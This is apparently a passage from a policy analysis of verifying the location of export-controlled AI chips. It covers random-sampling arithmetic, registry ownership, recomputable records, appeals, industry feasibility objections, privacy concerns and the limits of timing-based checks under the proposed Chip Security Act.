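If 1% of the chips are missing and the verifier checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. If only 0.1% were missing, the verifier would have to check about 3,000 chips to have the same chance.

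A clean sample therefore limits how many chips can be missing, but the limit may be loose. If all 300 sampled chips are in place, the missing share is probably below 1%, which in a fleet of 100,000 could still mean several hundred chips. If inspectors also recognise a missing chip only half the time, perhaps because replicas fool them, the chance of detecting a 1% loss with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%.

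The verifier also has to pick chips at random from the whole fleet rather than pick buildings and check the chips inside them. Suppose the fleet is spread evenly over 100 data centres and one of them is empty. Checking 100 chips in each of three randomly chosen data centres would find the empty one only 3% of the time. Choosing 300 chips from the whole fleet would find it 95% of the time, but those chips would be in about 95 different buildings. Site visits on that scale are expensive, so random samples are less suited to inspections than to the short-notice returns and document checks that Avellar and Grunewald describe.

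The owner must not know in advance which chips the verifier will choose. The list the verifier draws from must also be complete, because a chip that isn't on it can't be sampled.

### Who runs the system and holds the registry

When a chip changes hands several times, each owner might assume that checking it is someone else's job. CSET would put a single body in charge of tracking each chip's intended location. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

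BIS has the legal authority but lacks staff and modern technology. The chip designers have the identity keys and customer records, but they also profit from the sales. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, written for a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang (2026) told senators he had not believed that Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with the unexplained gap in its chip count, was diverting chips. *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings* (Yildirim, 2026) describes Megaspeed as now blacklisted. Nvidia says it is still investigating, and reports of diversion are not proof. Even so, a seller's trust in its customer is much weaker evidence than an outside check.

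Nvidia has since reorganised its oversight. It says a new chief compliance officer will report to both the chief executive and the board, which has set up a committee on national security and export controls. These changes may improve the company's checks, but they don't remove the conflict of interest, so CSET still seems right to want a third party certified by BIS to run the landmarks. It would also help if the third party only measured and reported results, leaving BIS to decide on any punishment.

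A registry is useful only if someone keeps it up to date. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. Paper trails now tend to stop when chips are resold, and this rule would cover those resales, at least among owners who obey it.

An operator certified by BIS would not satisfy every government. In mid-2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that it could track, locate and remotely disable its chips (Fortune, 2025). Under an international agreement, each side might want its own landmarks, or at least the raw measurements to repeat the calculation itself.

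### A record that others can recompute

A verdict such as "undecided" or "92% likely to be at the site" is hard to check on its own. In the example of the border 250 kilometres away, the verdict depended on how many bad landmarks the verifier allowed for, and an outsider who saw only the verdict could not have known this.

To let someone else repeat the work, a record needs:

- the claim, with the chip, region and period;
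- every challenge, signed reply and round-trip time, including failed attempts;
- the position and operator of each landmark, and when somebody last confirmed the position;
- the signal speed or calibration data used, and the number of bad landmarks allowed for;
- every other signal with its source and date, and the requests that got no answer;
- the priors and likelihoods, or the masses, with the reasons for them and any assumptions about dependence;
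- the version of the software, the thresholds, and the name of whoever made the decision.

The verifier should store all this when it makes the decision, because networks change and nobody can measure past delays again. Some of the record will be sensitive. An owner may not want competitors to see its sites, and a verifier may not want to publish every landmark's position. They could give the full record to an independent reviewer and publish a shorter version.

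### How an owner can contest a result

An accused owner should see the evidence about its own chips and have time to answer it. The right reply depends on the error in the evidence. Repair records can show that a technician swapped two boards, a network provider can confirm that traffic takes a long detour, and a company registration can explain an address record that points to a head office. The most convincing reply is usually to let an inspector in or send the chip to one.

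Someone other than the original verifier should then repeat the calculation with the new evidence. A reviewer who checks only whether staff followed the procedure could uphold a wrong result, such as one caused by a landmark registered in the wrong city. If the owner is right, the verifier has to correct the registry entry or landmark that caused the mistake, or the next check will produce the same alert.

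While the case is open, BIS could hold back further shipments to that owner. A hold would harm an honest owner, but BIS could lift it, so it needs less evidence than a penalty. Disabling chips remotely would be far more drastic. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the Chip Security Act as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster plans legislation that would go further than the present bill by requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU. A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. A false alarm could stop an honest owner's work, so acting on one would have to require much stronger evidence.

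### The dispute over feasibility

Industry groups have opposed compulsory tracking since the first version of the bill. In July 2025 several of them, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Transformer reports that they called the requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of feasibility and standards before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called tracking "new", "untested" and "potentially infeasible".

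Foster's contrary account of Nvidia's private view comes from an interview that *MIT Technology Review* published on 12 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him as saying the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation, so his account would be weak evidence on its own.

But it fits the release of Fleet Intelligence and Nvidia's public statements. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page for the bill, quotes the company as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Other companies can do this too. According to Reuters, two people familiar with Google's operations say it tracks the location of AI chips across its data centres for security.

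Locating recent chips that are running and online can therefore no longer reasonably be called infeasible. It is still partly fair to call it untested. Google has no reason to deceive itself about where its own chips are, so its system doesn't show how well timing would work against an owner determined to defeat it, and neither do the published trials.

The trade associations want tracking "validated at a global deployment scale" before it becomes compulsory. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because nobody can validate a system worldwide without deploying it. CSET's proposed trial period would avoid both the catch-22 and the problem of making an unvalidated system compulsory, if it included some people trying to cheat.

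Some critics also said 180 days was too short, because major changes to a chip's architecture take two or three years. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that introducing tracking could take as little as six months, since the identity keys are already in the chips. The June text of the bill allows a year, which makes the critics' objection less pressing.

Data centres with no outside network connection are harder to verify, because a landmark can't reach their chips to time a response. The Action Fund replies that the bill also accepts on-site audits and company certifications. These give the sites a legal way to comply, but audits cost more, and the reliability of a certification depends on the company that signs it.

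### Privacy and security

Hoefer (2025), a government-relations strategist writing soon after the bill first appeared, warns in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking could create a worldwide record of sensitive sites. The Action Fund answers that Nvidia's customers already collect more revealing data on each GPU, such as its temperature and power use, and that a timing check gives only an approximate location, accurate to about 50 miles (80 kilometres). Among the trials described earlier, only the best B200 test gave a disc that small, and the H100 demonstration was accurate to about 500 kilometres. Lower accuracy supports the Action Fund's privacy argument but makes the checks less useful near borders.

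The registry is a bigger privacy risk than the timing, since it would list the intended site of every chip. The Action Fund says location data would stay with companies unless they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The reporting clause in the June text weakens that assurance, because companies might have to report unconfirmed chips, and most of those will be where they should be.

Hoefer objects on security grounds to adding location beacons, satellite receivers or features that "call home", and says that owners could disable pings or route them through other machines. Checking location by timing signed replies needs no beacon or satellite receiver, and blocking or rerouting the pings would not show that a chip is where it should be. The objection is therefore weaker against this method than against the designs Hoefer had in mind.

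The Action Fund argues that timing would use GPUs' existing attestation channels and so introduce no new hardware weakness. But new software can have its own weaknesses, and R Street's concern about opening a path into the chip's protected area is still a reason for careful outside review.

Some critics make a poor comparison between the bill and the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption device from the 1990s that let officials read private messages. A location check does not reveal what a chip is computing. But the Action Fund overstates its own case when it says the bill forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as *requiring* them.

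Foreign customers may distrust tracked chips whatever the bill says, and could turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, which would undermine the American lead that export controls are meant to protect. Supporters reply that the main alternative to location checks is to refuse exports to whole regions with a smuggling problem, which would push customers away faster. Neither side offers figures for lost sales. Nvidia has also decided to require Fleet Intelligence for overseas neoclouds, so many foreign customers will have to accept tracking whether or not the bill passes.

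### Whether location checks would help

*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang said at the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". In 2025 the industry could still argue that there was little smuggling to catch. The remaining disagreement is about whether location checks would do much to stop it.

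Hoefer is largely right to expect honest companies to bear the cost of compliance and of false alarms. In the example at the start of this section, 85% of alerts concerned chips that were where they should be. But Hoefer's expectation that smugglers will find ways round the system is too pessimistic, because evasion costs them money and limits how they can use the chips, for example by keeping them offline.

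Remote use is a more serious limit of location checks, and better timing will not remove it. Hoefer raises it, as did Representative Jim Himes, the incoming chair of the House Intelligence Committee, in remarks to CNN that Yildirim quotes. Hoefer's preferred remedies, such as better customer vetting and closer monitoring of cloud companies, address remote use more directly. But they would not reveal that a reseller had shipped chips to China, so they complement location checks rather than replace them.

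Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips, and that this might soon change. Congress's support for new chip restrictions in December 2026 suggests that the government still wants to restrict access.

CSET cautiously supports location checks because they would produce leads, but it warns of "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

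The arithmetic of false alarms supports CSET's preference for timing checks backed by a small number of inspections. An alert that is right 15% of the time is far too weak to justify punishing anyone, but an inspector who follows it is 15 times as likely to find a diverted chip as one who picks a chip at random. That is a large gain for an agency with few inspectors, although it applies only to chips that come online.
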